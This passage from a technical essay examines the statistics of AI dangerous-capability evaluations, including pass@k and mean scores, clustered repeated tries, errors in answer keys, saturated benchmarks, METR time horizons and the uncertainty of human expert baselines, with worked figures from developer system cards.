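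Stopping early saves tries only on average, and a few stray successes make the test long. A model that succeeds once, and is later cleared, needs 57 tries, and one that succeeds twice needs 82. Testers therefore usually set a maximum, but *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) contains a proof that no rule limited to n tries is better at clearing safe models than the ordinary test that uses all n, if both are equally strict with dangerous ones. In a study of online experiments, *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* (2026), the sequential test fell short of its 80% power target on heavily skewed data, and a fixed-length test did better.

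Extending a test informally raises the error rate without anyone noticing. Suppose a developer plans 29 tries with no successes allowed, which would rule out a 10% success rate with 95% confidence. The model succeeds once, so the developer extends the test to 46 tries, because a test planned at that length would allow one success. Because it has two chances to pass, a model with a true success rate of 10% would pass 7.2% of the time instead of 5%.

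### When some tries succeed

Once a model succeeds on some tries, the developer has to choose how to summarise them. There are four common measures:

- The mean score is the average over all tries. For tasks marked right or wrong, it estimates the per-attempt success rate.
- Best of k is the highest score in k tries, which suits work with partial credit.
- Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k tries. For one task with rate p, it is 1 − (1 − p)^k.
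- Pass^k is the chance of success on every one of k tries, or p^k.

| Per-attempt rate | At least one success in 10 tries | At least one success in 100 tries | Success on all 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | almost 0% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 0% |
| 10% | 65% | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 35% |

A model that succeeds 1% of the time will usually show no success in ten tries, but someone who can make 100 tries will probably succeed at least once. Ruling out an attack therefore takes many more failed tries than the attacker would make. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with k independent tries has less than a 10% chance of success, a developer needs about 28 × k tries with no success. For an attacker with 100 tries, that is more than 2,800.

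Low rates add up over many attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it produced only its single most probable response. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The experiment measured refusals, not ability, but the same arithmetic applies to a model that rarely solves a task.

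Scoring a model by the best of several tries in effect lowers the cutoff, so the choice of measure can change which side of the cutoff a model is on. Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4 by best of five on one of its two long virology tasks and by pass@5 on the other, and compared both scores with the same cutoffs. A model that just reaches the lower cutoff, 50%, on pass@5 might succeed on as few as 13% of single tries.

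### Whether an attacker can tell which answer is right

Anthropic made the opposite choice for another test in the same document, preferring the mean score to the best of 30 attempts at each question. The nonprofit SecureBio had written the test's "creative biology" questions as a weak stand-in for the knowledge needed to develop novel biological weapons. Opus 4's mean score was 0.45 ± 0.08, and its best-of-30 score was 0.81. Anthropic chose the mean because the answers are hard to verify and an adversary would not know which of the 30 was correct.

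That is right for an attacker who picks an answer blindly, because their expected score is the mean. An attacker who could always recognise the correct answer would score 0.81. Most real attackers would be somewhere in between, since there are several imperfect ways to check an answer.

One way to pick out the correct answer from repeated attempts is to see which answer comes up most often. If the correct answer appears in 45% of tries and the wrong ones are all different, the most common answer is almost certainly correct. But it may be wrong if the model keeps making the same mistake.

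An attacker can also use a check that is right more often than not. Suppose the check accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the attacker keeps trying until an answer passes. If the model is right on 45% of tries, the accepted answer is right 69% of the time. If the model is right on only 1% of tries, the accepted answer is right less than 3% of the time, because the model gives 99 wrong answers for every right one. Anthropic's reason is therefore strongest where successes are rare, and weaker for a test on which the model was already right nearly half the time.

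The attacker could also have a model do the checking, but repeating the check adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten ratings of the same item by one model gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, because the model tends to repeat its errors.

Anthropic treated the creative biology test as only weak evidence. It compared Opus 4's mean score with Claude Sonnet 3.7's 0.41 and found no strong gain. It gave best-of-30 scores only for its two new models, so we cannot tell whether the best performance had improved.

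The right measure depends on what happens after a failed try. Someone looking for a software flaw can test each attack on a private copy of the program, see at once whether it works, and try again, so the right measure is pass@k, with k set to the number of tries the attacker can make. An intruder in a live network may alert the defenders with the first mistake, so the success rate on a single try matters more. Reliability matters most in a long operation where every step has to work. Ten independent steps that each succeed 90% of the time will all succeed only about 35% of the time. For advice that the attacker cannot check, the mean is the natural starting point, adjusted upwards if some checks are available.

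A model may solve many more tasks at least once than it solves on every attempt. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of planning and optimisation problems, an agent solved 11 of the 34 hard tasks at least once in three runs, but only one of them in all three.

*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025), by the AI security company Irregular, proposes a way to fix the measure in advance. Irregular runs each test many times, plots the success rate against task difficulty, and finds the difficulty at which the curve crosses a preset rate such as 10%. Choosing that rate also involves deciding how many tries attackers might make, since 22 independent tries at 10% each give a 90% chance of at least one success.

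### Ten tries at each of ten tasks

The formula for pass@k applies to one task at a time. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several AI agents ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. One agent succeeded on 34.4% of tries. If every task had been equally hard for that agent, it would have solved 88% of them at least once in five tries and 0.5% of them every time. It actually solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time. The agent solved some tasks almost always and others almost never, so five tries at one task gave the researchers much less information than one try at each of five different tasks would have. For the same reason, Opus 4's best-of-30 score on the creative biology questions was 0.81 instead of nearly 1.

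Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation (ρ). *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines it as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks, with the rest coming from the agent's inconsistency on the same task. If ρ is 0, every attempt adds independent evidence, while if ρ is 1, the model always gets the same result on the same task, so repeating it adds no information. For the agent above, ρ is roughly 0.6. This estimate is calculated from the published figures and assumes that the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1.

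*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) explains that m tries at each of n tasks provide about as much information as nm/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent tries, where ρ is the correlation between tries at the same task. With ρ = 0.5, ten tries at each of ten tasks are equivalent to 100/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 18, independent tries. The next table gives the results for other combinations of tasks and tries at the same correlation.

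| Tasks | Tries per task | Total tries | Worth in independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 18 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 67 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

With only ten tasks, repeated attempts can never give more information than 20 independent tries would, however many the developer runs. For a score of 50%, the margin of error is about 10 points either way with 100 independent tries, but about 23 points with 18. A developer that ignored the clustering would report an interval less than half as wide as it should be.

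Whether the correlation between attempts at the same task matters depends on what the score is meant to describe. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If a developer only wants to know how a model does on these ten tasks, enough repeated attempts can make the uncertainty as small as the developer likes. A capability threshold concerns the wider population, because an attacker will not be limited to the developer's tasks.

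The simplest correction is to calculate one average per task and measure how much those averages vary. With equal numbers of tries per task, this is almost the same as using clustered standard errors, which treat the tries at each task as a group. In *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026), a study of AI code review, an apparent gain disappeared after this correction because it had all come from one of eight cases. The study's test could find a significant difference only if at least six of the eight cases differed, all in the same direction, and more repeats of the same cases could not change that.

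Scores also vary from run to run. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, the highest and lowest scores from ten identical runs on a set of 500 tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent averaged 23.9%, with single runs between 21.4% and 26.4%. The variation remained even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove the randomness from a model's output.

Some of the variation comes from outside the model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap on a coding benchmark between the setups with the most and least computing resources. Repeating the test on the same setup would not remove this systematic error.

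### Borrowing strength from other tasks

A hierarchical model groups tries by task and tasks by broader area. It assumes that the success rates of related tasks come from a common distribution, so results on one task help to estimate the others. A task's estimate moves a long way towards the group average if it is based on three tries, but hardly moves if it is based on 300.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical framework, built at the UK AI Security Institute, for tests with fewer than 20 results each. It produces a range of probable success rates, which a developer can use to estimate the probability that the true rate exceeds a given threshold. Luettgau and colleagues argue that this matters most for scores close to the threshold.

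The structure also affects the overall score. In one of their examples, a model answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The average across all the answers is 78%, because there were far more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated overall performance at about 66%, midway between the two areas, with a much wider interval. A threshold of 70% would fall between these two overall estimates.

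A Bayesian analysis requires the developer to state its starting assumptions, which affect the answer when there are few data. After 20 failures in 20 tries, assuming at the start that all success rates are equally probable gives an upper bound of 13%. A common alternative that puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100% gives about 9%. Developers should therefore fix the assumptions before seeing the results.

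Clustering also weakens a result with no successes. If a model fails all ten tries at each of ten tasks, the formula for independent tries gives an upper bound of 3% on its success rate. If ρ is 0.5, the 100 tries are equivalent to about 18 independent ones, and the bound is about 15%. But ρ cannot be estimated when every try fails, so the developer has to take a value from other tasks. The cautious choice is to count each task once, which gives a bound of 26%.

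### Successes too rare to see

A model that succeeds on 1% of tries has a 90% chance of failing all ten tries in a test, which is the same result as a model that cannot do the task at all. Given 1,000 tries, it will almost certainly succeed at least once. A developer who wants to predict results at 1,000 tries from a test with ten needs to assume something about how hard the unsolved tasks are.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, compared several ways of predicting pass@k at large k against results from 10,000 tries per problem. The usual method plots pass@k for small k on logarithmic scales and extends the line. They found it unreliable, partly because the trend can change as k grows. They instead assume that success rates across problems follow a beta distribution, fit it to the observed counts, including the zeros,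 and calculate pass@k from it. They also spend most of the tries on problems the model has not yet solved, because those determine pass@k at large k. A test for pass@1000 should therefore be designed differently from a test for the mean success rate, which gains most from extra tasks.

The method assumes that attempts are independent and have a fixed success rate. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attackers who learn from their failures, for example by feeding an error message back to the model. Such attackers will usually need fewer attempts than the forecast implies, so evaluators who rely on it are likely to miss threshold crossings.

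Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of rare harmful answers by altering the model's internal activity so that it gives them more often. They sample from the altered version and weight each answer by how much less probable it would have been from the original. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and overall they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repetition. This works well for refusals, because the model already has the knowledge to answer and the alteration only has to make it refuse less often. For an ability that the model barely has, a developer would first need an altered version that succeeds more often, and there may be no easy way to make one.

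Tests can also miss a rare success because they don't include the prompt that would produce it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how often real users will send such prompts by extrapolating from the highest-risk prompts in a test. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution's tail. A log-normal distribution, a standard choice, slightly underestimated the risk of the most extreme prompts, so it greatly underestimated how often users would send one.

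## How finely can a test set measure?

The questions in a test are a sample of all those the developer could have asked. The same model would have scored a little higher or lower on other questions of the same kind. Repeated attempts at the chosen questions do not remove this item sampling error. For n independent questions and a model with a true success rate of p, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n).

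### A line at 27 out of 33

In May 2025 Anthropic set the threshold on its 33 questions about biological weapons at 27 successes, or 82%. The table shows how often models of different ability would reach that threshold. The calculation, which is not Anthropic's, assumes that the questions are independent and the grading is perfect.

| True success rate | Chance of 27 or more successes |
|---|---|
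| 70% | 9% |
| 75% | 25% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 85% | 78% |
| 90% | 96% |

A model with a true rate of 80% would reach the threshold in half of its tests. A model at 75% would reach it in a quarter of its tests, and one at 90% would still fall short in about one test in 24.

The test can still be informative about a model far from the line. Claude Opus 4 succeeded on 17 questions, and a model with a true rate of 80% would score that low in fewer than one in 4,000 tests. Anthropic reported inconsistent grading on this test, which would make such a low score somewhat less rare.

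Suppose the line is 80% and a model's true rate is 75%. The number of questions needed to show that the model is below the line is

n = [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the line and p₁ is the model's true rate. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.842. The numerator is (0.784 + 0.364)², or 1.32, and the denominator is 0.0025, so the developer needs about 530 questions. The next table gives the smallest shortfall below an 80% line that tests of other lengths can detect with the same power. The figure for 33 questions is rough.

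| Questions | Smallest detectable shortfall |
|---|---|
| 33 | 21 points |
| 100 | 12 points |
| 200 | 8 points |
| 530 | 5 points |
| 2,000 | 2.5 points |

Comparing two models takes more questions than comparing one model with a fixed threshold, because both scores are noisy. Distinguishing a score of 75% from one of 80% would take about 1,100 questions per model if the two models answered different questions. It takes fewer if both answer the same questions, because a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other.

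These figures are optimistic. Ten questions about one pathogen give less information than ten about different pathogens. Test writers also write the questions that occur to them rather than drawing at random from a complete list, and the formula does not account for any bias in that choice.

### One point above the line

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had scored 0.81 and 0.87 on its two long virology tasks. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable, so both scores qualified. The 0.87 is the more secure result. If each score were the share of independent steps that the model got right, a test would need about 230 steps to show reliably that a true rate of 0.87 is above 0.80, but about 12,400 to show the same for a true rate of 0.81. Two tasks are also too few to estimate how the model would do on a third.

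The extra hundredth made little difference because Anthropic was already, as a precaution, treating earlier models as if they had crossed the threshold for help with known weapons.

A score also depends on the software that runs the test. Anthropic updated its multiple-choice virology exam to support the thinking and effort settings of newer models, and reported two older models' scores on both versions.

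| Model | Old implementation | Updated implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The update reversed the order of the two models. Anthropic did not consider the changes of three or four points meaningful, which is reasonable. All four scores are far above the exam's line of 0.221. If the line had been 0.57, however, Opus 5 would have crossed it only in the old version and Mythos 5 only in the new one. A developer that changes a test between models therefore needs to run some models on both versions, as Anthropic did, to see how much of a score difference comes from the software.

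### Wrong answer keys

Some questions in a test have the wrong answer marked as correct. Suppose that this is true of a share e of the questions, and that a model's real accuracy is a. On those questions the developer marks right answers wrong, and marks a wrong answer right only if it happens to match the faulty key. If the chance of such a match is m, then

measured score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a) × e × m

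If a fraction e of the answer keys is wrong, a perfect model scores 1 − e. With 10% of the keys wrong, a model can score above 90% only by matching wrong keys. The table uses a 10% error rate and assumes that wrong answers never match a wrong key.

| Real accuracy | Measured score | Share of marked errors that are the key's fault |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 13% |
| 80% | 72% | 29% |
| 90% | 81% | 47% |
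| 95% | 85.5% | 66% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% |

If errors in the answer key cause 10% of correct answers to be marked wrong, a model needs a real accuracy of about 89% to reach a threshold of 80%. A model with a real accuracy of 85% has crossed the threshold but scores 76.5%, so the developer misses the crossing. Adding more questions would not remove this error, because it is systematic. If the developer knows the error rate, it can correct for this by lowering the threshold to 72%. If the threshold is a human score marked with the same key, the errors lower both scores and much of the bias cancels out.

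A multiple-choice test with 10% wrong keys behaves almost the same way. If an incorrect answer matches the faulty key a quarter of the time, the model with 85% true accuracy scores 76.9% instead of 76.5%. The bias would be smaller if models tended to make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key.

Recent audits have found error rates from well under 10% to more than 20%. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) checked a test of medical calculations by running five copies of an AI auditor on each of its 1,047 questions. At least four of the five copies flagged the reference answer as suspicious in 279 cases (26.6%). Some answers rested on facts misread from the patient's notes, others rested on a faulty scoring rule, and some questions had no answer in the notes. These are likely errors, so the figure is an estimate.

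Wrong answer keys are most common among the questions that look hardest. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, experts reviewed 40 of the multiple-choice questions after the models had taken the test. They recommended revising or removing 16 of the 20 hardest, compared with 5 of the other 20.

Selection explains part of this. Benchmark builders often make a test harder by keeping only the questions that a model fails, and a question with a wrong key nearly always passes that filter. As an invented example, suppose 2% of the original keys are wrong, the model's real accuracy is 90%, and its answers again never match a wrong key by accident. About 17% of the questions it fails will then have wrong keys.

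*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined this effect in image recognition. Two AI judges agreed that 23.2% of a sample of 598 images from ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of difficult pictures, had no correct label. The judges missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found, so the real error rate is probably higher. Correcting the labels raised the best model's score from 42.5% to 53.0%, close to the 55% that the formula above gives when m is zero, but hardly changed the ranking of the models. Wrong labels therefore matter less when choosing the best model than when comparing one model with a fixed threshold.

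Other tests have far fewer errors. For *Physics* (2025), a set of university-level questions, the researchers looked for cases where two models gave the same answer but the reference answer was different. They rederived 157 of these reference answers and confirmed only six errors. This screen misses errors on questions where the models disagree, but it finds the worst ones with little work.

Anthropic warned that the automatic scoring of its DNA-design test may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not produce a working virus. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one pathogen out of ten. That would have reached the 2025 cutoff, but by September 2026 even Anthropic's lower level of concern required all ten. Anthropic plans to retire the test because it doubts that the scores are a good indication of whether the designs would work.

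### When a test runs out

Correcting a test's errors can also show that the test is close to saturation, meaning that the best models score near the maximum. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physicists reviewed cases from several leading benchmarks, each in their own subfield. They checked the question and its reference solution before deciding whether the model or the grader had made the mistake. They repaired faulty questions in two of the benchmarks and excluded them from the others. After these corrections, the leading benchmarks were close to saturation.

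A saturated test cannot rule out a danger, because every new model passes the line. It also cannot show how far past the line a model is. A model that gets all 33 questions right has a true success rate of at least 91% on similar questions, with 95% confidence, but a much more capable model would get the same score. Anthropic had this problem in September 2026 with a test of whether a model can run influence campaigns. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range linked to the company's threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as "inconclusive" because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people.

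METR's time horizons are the best-documented case of a test running out. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model completes half the time. METR times people on each task, runs the model on it several times, and fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task, t is the time people need to complete it, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

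The confidence intervals are wide. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, or a factor of 2.2 either way. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) describes a factor of two in each direction as common and attributes most of the uncertainty to the choice of tasks, because only about 230 tasks cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, so an interval of a factor of two each way covers about seven months of progress.

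A few tasks can change the estimate substantially. In METR's March analysis, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite. Without the 34 tasks whose contents are public, it fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from a handful of optimisation tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate. If a developer had set a threshold of eight hours, whether Opus 4.6 crossed it would have depended on whether the developer counted the public tasks.

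The estimated time horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, which could only raise its success rate, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, and with no tasks longer than 30 hours, there was little data to constrain its far end. Using other reasonable curves changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5. On the original curve, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours at 50% reliability but only a little over an hour at 80%, so a threshold stated as a time horizon also has to specify the reliability.

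The time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the confidence intervals widen by 14% when they include uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is more certain than any one model's time horizon, which is what a threshold decision depends on.

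METR enlarged its test suite in January 2026, but models soon outgrew it. In May METR warned on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its estimates, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. METR could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities from these tests. It still judged that the model was probably unable to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the model's poor choices in a more open-ended research task and partly on the trend and some information from Anthropic.

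Once the suite ran out, METR depended more on the company whose model it was assessing, and by September this dependence had grown. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 mainly from what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It supplemented this with its own tests, which it had ten working days to run. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied mostly on one task and information from Anthropic to conclude that the model was a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers.

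In November Kinniment and colleagues published results from new and harder tasks, on which public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. The update also includes tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful. Tasks like this leave plenty of room to measure improvement beyond current models, but a program cannot score them, so the results depend on human graders' judgement.

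## How uncertain is the human yardstick?

On many capability tests the line is a human score. Developers want to know whether a model does as well as an expert, and they find out how well experts do by testing some. A different group of experts would have scored a little higher or lower, so the line is an estimate too. Comparing a model with it involves two errors, one from measuring the model and one from measuring the people. If the errors are independent, they combine as

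standard error of the difference = √(standard error of the model's score² + standard error of the human score²)

A developer that treats the human score as exact leaves out the second term, and its confidence interval is too narrow.

### The virologists behind 22.1%

Anthropic set its 22.1% threshold on the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio built from 322 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that virologists wrote the questions from their own laboratory experience, and that other experts reviewed them without knowing who had written them. For the human baseline, virologists answered only questions in the areas they had named as their strongest. According to Zhang and colleagues, the virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and help from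 colleagues.

The human participants averaged 22.1%, partly because the scoring is strict. Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. Someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time, independently, will get a five-statement question right 22% of the time.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same 36 virologists but sets its line at 31%, an estimate of their 80th percentile, instead of at their average. OpenAI based the estimate on the expert at the 78th percentile, who scored 30.8%. A model that scored 27.5% would have crossed Anthropic's line but not OpenAI's.

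It is less clear whether the model beat the average expert. The following estimate is not SecureBio's. If the experts' scores follow a bell curve, a mean of 22.1% and a 78th percentile of 30.8% imply a standard deviation of about 11 points, which gives the average of 36 people a standard error of 1.9 points. The model's own standard error on 322 questions is 2.5 points. Counting only the model's error, the interval for its 5.4-point lead is 0.5 to 10.3, which excludes zero. Counting both errors, the interval is −0.7 to 11.5, so the lead could be due to chance.

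Experts answered questions only in their best subjects, while models answered every question, so SecureBio also compared each expert with the model on that expert's own questions. OpenAI's o3, which scored 43.8% overall, beat 94% of the virologists. If 36 virologists took part in that comparison, o3 beat 34, and the share of all such virologists it would beat could be from 81% to 99%. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 33.6% overall, which is above OpenAI's threshold for the 80th percentile, but SecureBio ranked it at only the 75th. A model's percentile can therefore depend on which questions the developer compares.

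Current models score so far above the human threshold on this exam that uncertainty in the threshold doesn't change the conclusion that they have crossed it. The uncertainty matters on tests where models and people still have similar scores.

### Percentiles and top scores

One such test is a design task from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. Participants receive RNA sequences with measured scores, but no explanation of what the scores mean. They must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score highly. Dyno has tested 57 people since 2018. Anthropic describes them as coming from the "leading edge" of the US labour market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic has two thresholds for this task. A model crosses one if its mean result beats the 75th percentile of the participants, and the other if it beats the top participant.

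The 75th percentile of 57 people is not the 75th percentile of everyone who could have taken the test. If the 57 are a random sample, the standard error of the percentile is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 57) = 0.057

so a 95% interval extends 11 points either way. The score that Anthropic calls the 75th percentile could plausibly be anything from about the 64th to the 86th percentile of the population. Mythos 5.1 exceeded this line on both parts of the task. On prediction it also beat the 90th-percentile score, so the conclusion there is fairly safe.

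Smaller groups give much less precise thresholds. OpenAI set two other biology thresholds at the 80th percentile of expert performance, one based on 19 scientists with PhDs and the other on 12. If the threshold is the 16th-lowest of 19 scores, its true position is between the 60th and 94th percentiles. If it is the 10th-lowest of 12, the range is from the 52nd to the 95th, so a threshold meant to represent a strong expert might represent an ordinary one.

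The top participant's score is a worse threshold than the group's average, though beating it sounds like a stricter and simpler test. As the group grows, the average stabilizes, but the top score keeps rising because each new person is another chance to beat the record. The table assumes that people's scores follow a bell curve and gives all values in standard deviations of those scores.

| People tested | Typical error of the average | Typical error of the 75th percentile | Expected top score, above the average | Typical error of the top score |
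|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 1.6 | 0.57 |
| 57 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 2.3 | 0.46 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 3.0 | 0.37 |

With 57 people, the top score is about two and a half times as noisy as the 75th percentile. If Dyno tested another 57 people from the same population, there would be an even chance that one of them beat the current top score, and a model that had crossed the threshold might then be below it.

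The number of attempts the model gets also matters. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 eight times, and one attempt beat the top participant on prediction. If each attempt were only as good as a randomly chosen participant, there would still be a 12% chance (8 in 65) that at least one of the eight beat all 57 people. Anthropic's line uses the mean of the attempts, which avoids the problem. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT Rosalind* compares the best of ten submissions with 57 human scores on Dyno's task, and puts the model above the 95th percentile on prediction and around the 84th on design. The best of ten randomly chosen people would be at about the 91st percentile on average, so the design result is compatible with a model whose typical attempt is no better than a typical participant's.

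Top scores can also appear under other names, such as "human-solvable." *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) compares Anthropic's models with experts on bioinformatics problems. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*, Anthropic called 76 of the problems "human-solvable" because at least one of up to five experts had solved them, while no expert solved the other 23. A panel of five will fail about a third of the time on a problem that one expert in five can solve, so a larger panel would probably have solved some of the 23.

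### Who takes the test, and how hard they try

A larger sample does not help if it contains the wrong people. OpenAI required its 19 scientists to have a PhD and more than a year of laboratory work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, which suits its aim of comparing AI with the full range of human ability. Neither group is right for every threshold. Anthropic's higher threshold for biology is about replacing world-leading specialists, and none of the baselines above measures such people separately.

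Developers also have to decide whether to compare a model with one expert or a group. For a set of 60 questions about unwritten laboratory know-how, OpenAI took the most common expert answer to each question and used the combined score, 80%, as its baseline. A group's most common answer is usually right more often than any one member is, so this baseline is probably higher than the average expert's score. The gap between group and individual answers can be large. On the virology exam, individual virologists matched the answer key, which a few virologists had agreed on, less than a quarter of the time.

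Some human baselines now include people who use AI. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build and improve AI agents, two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours, and both could use an assistant running Claude Opus 4.8. Neither they nor an agent running the same model was consistently ahead. This comparison is a fair way to test whether a person still adds anything, but a poor way to set a danger threshold. The human score rises as assistants improve, so a model could become much more capable without getting any closer to the threshold.

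Human scores also depend on how hard people try. Most of the novices who answered the written questions in the study by Zhang and colleagues were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. The researchers point out that these staff had little reason to cheat, though the arrangement also gave them little reason to persist with a hard question. The RNA participants may have been more motivated, since Anthropic calls them "candidates" at one point, which suggests that Dyno uses the task for hiring.

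A tired, rushed or badly paid group sets the human baseline too low, which causes false alarms. Drop-out usually has the opposite effect. If the weakest quarter of a group gives up and the developer counts only those who finish, the 75th percentile of the finishers is the 81st percentile of everyone who started, so a model has to do better to cross it. The developer can also make the mistake of counting only the model's successes. *AppSci-Bench* compares each human attempt with the mean of three *successful* builds by the agent, which overstates the agent's ability if some of its builds failed.

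### What an equal budget would mean

On the RNA task, Anthropic told people to spend no more than two to three hours. Each model attempt had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and an allowance of one million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). An outside review in September 2026 estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, despite the similar time limits. It priced the tokens at $50 and a scientist's time in this field at $150 to $250 an hour. At those rates, one human attempt would cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the model's. The review's range is lower, so it must allow for other differences.

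If the review is right, the model might have scored higher with more tokens, and the comparison understates what it can do. Some evidence supports this. When Anthropic gave models a 24-hour budget, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts, Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. But because Anthropic changed the budget and the information together, the gain can't be attributed to the budget alone, and Anthropic says these results aren't comparable with the human scores.

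Giving a model and a person equal time is a weak standard because a model can read and write far faster. Equal spending is better, and Anthropic's threshold for automated research uses a version of it, requiring that the model be able to replace the company's researchers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. But a dollar buys more tokens each year, so the same model would get a larger token budget in a later test. Anthropic's eight attempts at $50 each cost $400 in total, about as much as one human attempt, but Anthropic averaged them, so the extra spending made the estimate more precise without raising the score.

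*TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in choosing AI experiments, comes closer to giving humans and AI systems equal conditions. Its 24 experts, recruited from organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had the same computing power and time as the AI systems and used the same coding model. They were also paid for 4 to 16 hours of reading on the subject beforehand, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The weak point is the threshold, which is the best human attempt at each task. Some tasks may have had only two attempts, and the better of two people is on average only about half a standard deviation above the mean.

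When testing for a dangerous capability, a developer should give the human experts enough time and tools to show what they can do, and give the model as large a budget as a determined user could afford. The model should not be held to the experts' budget, because an attacker would not stop at a token limit set for a fair comparison. A model that beats the experts on a smaller budget has clearly crossed the threshold, but one that falls short on a smaller budget might still cross it with a larger one. Reporting how the model's score changes with its budget would show whether the limit affected the result.

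### Better baselines, or a fixed line

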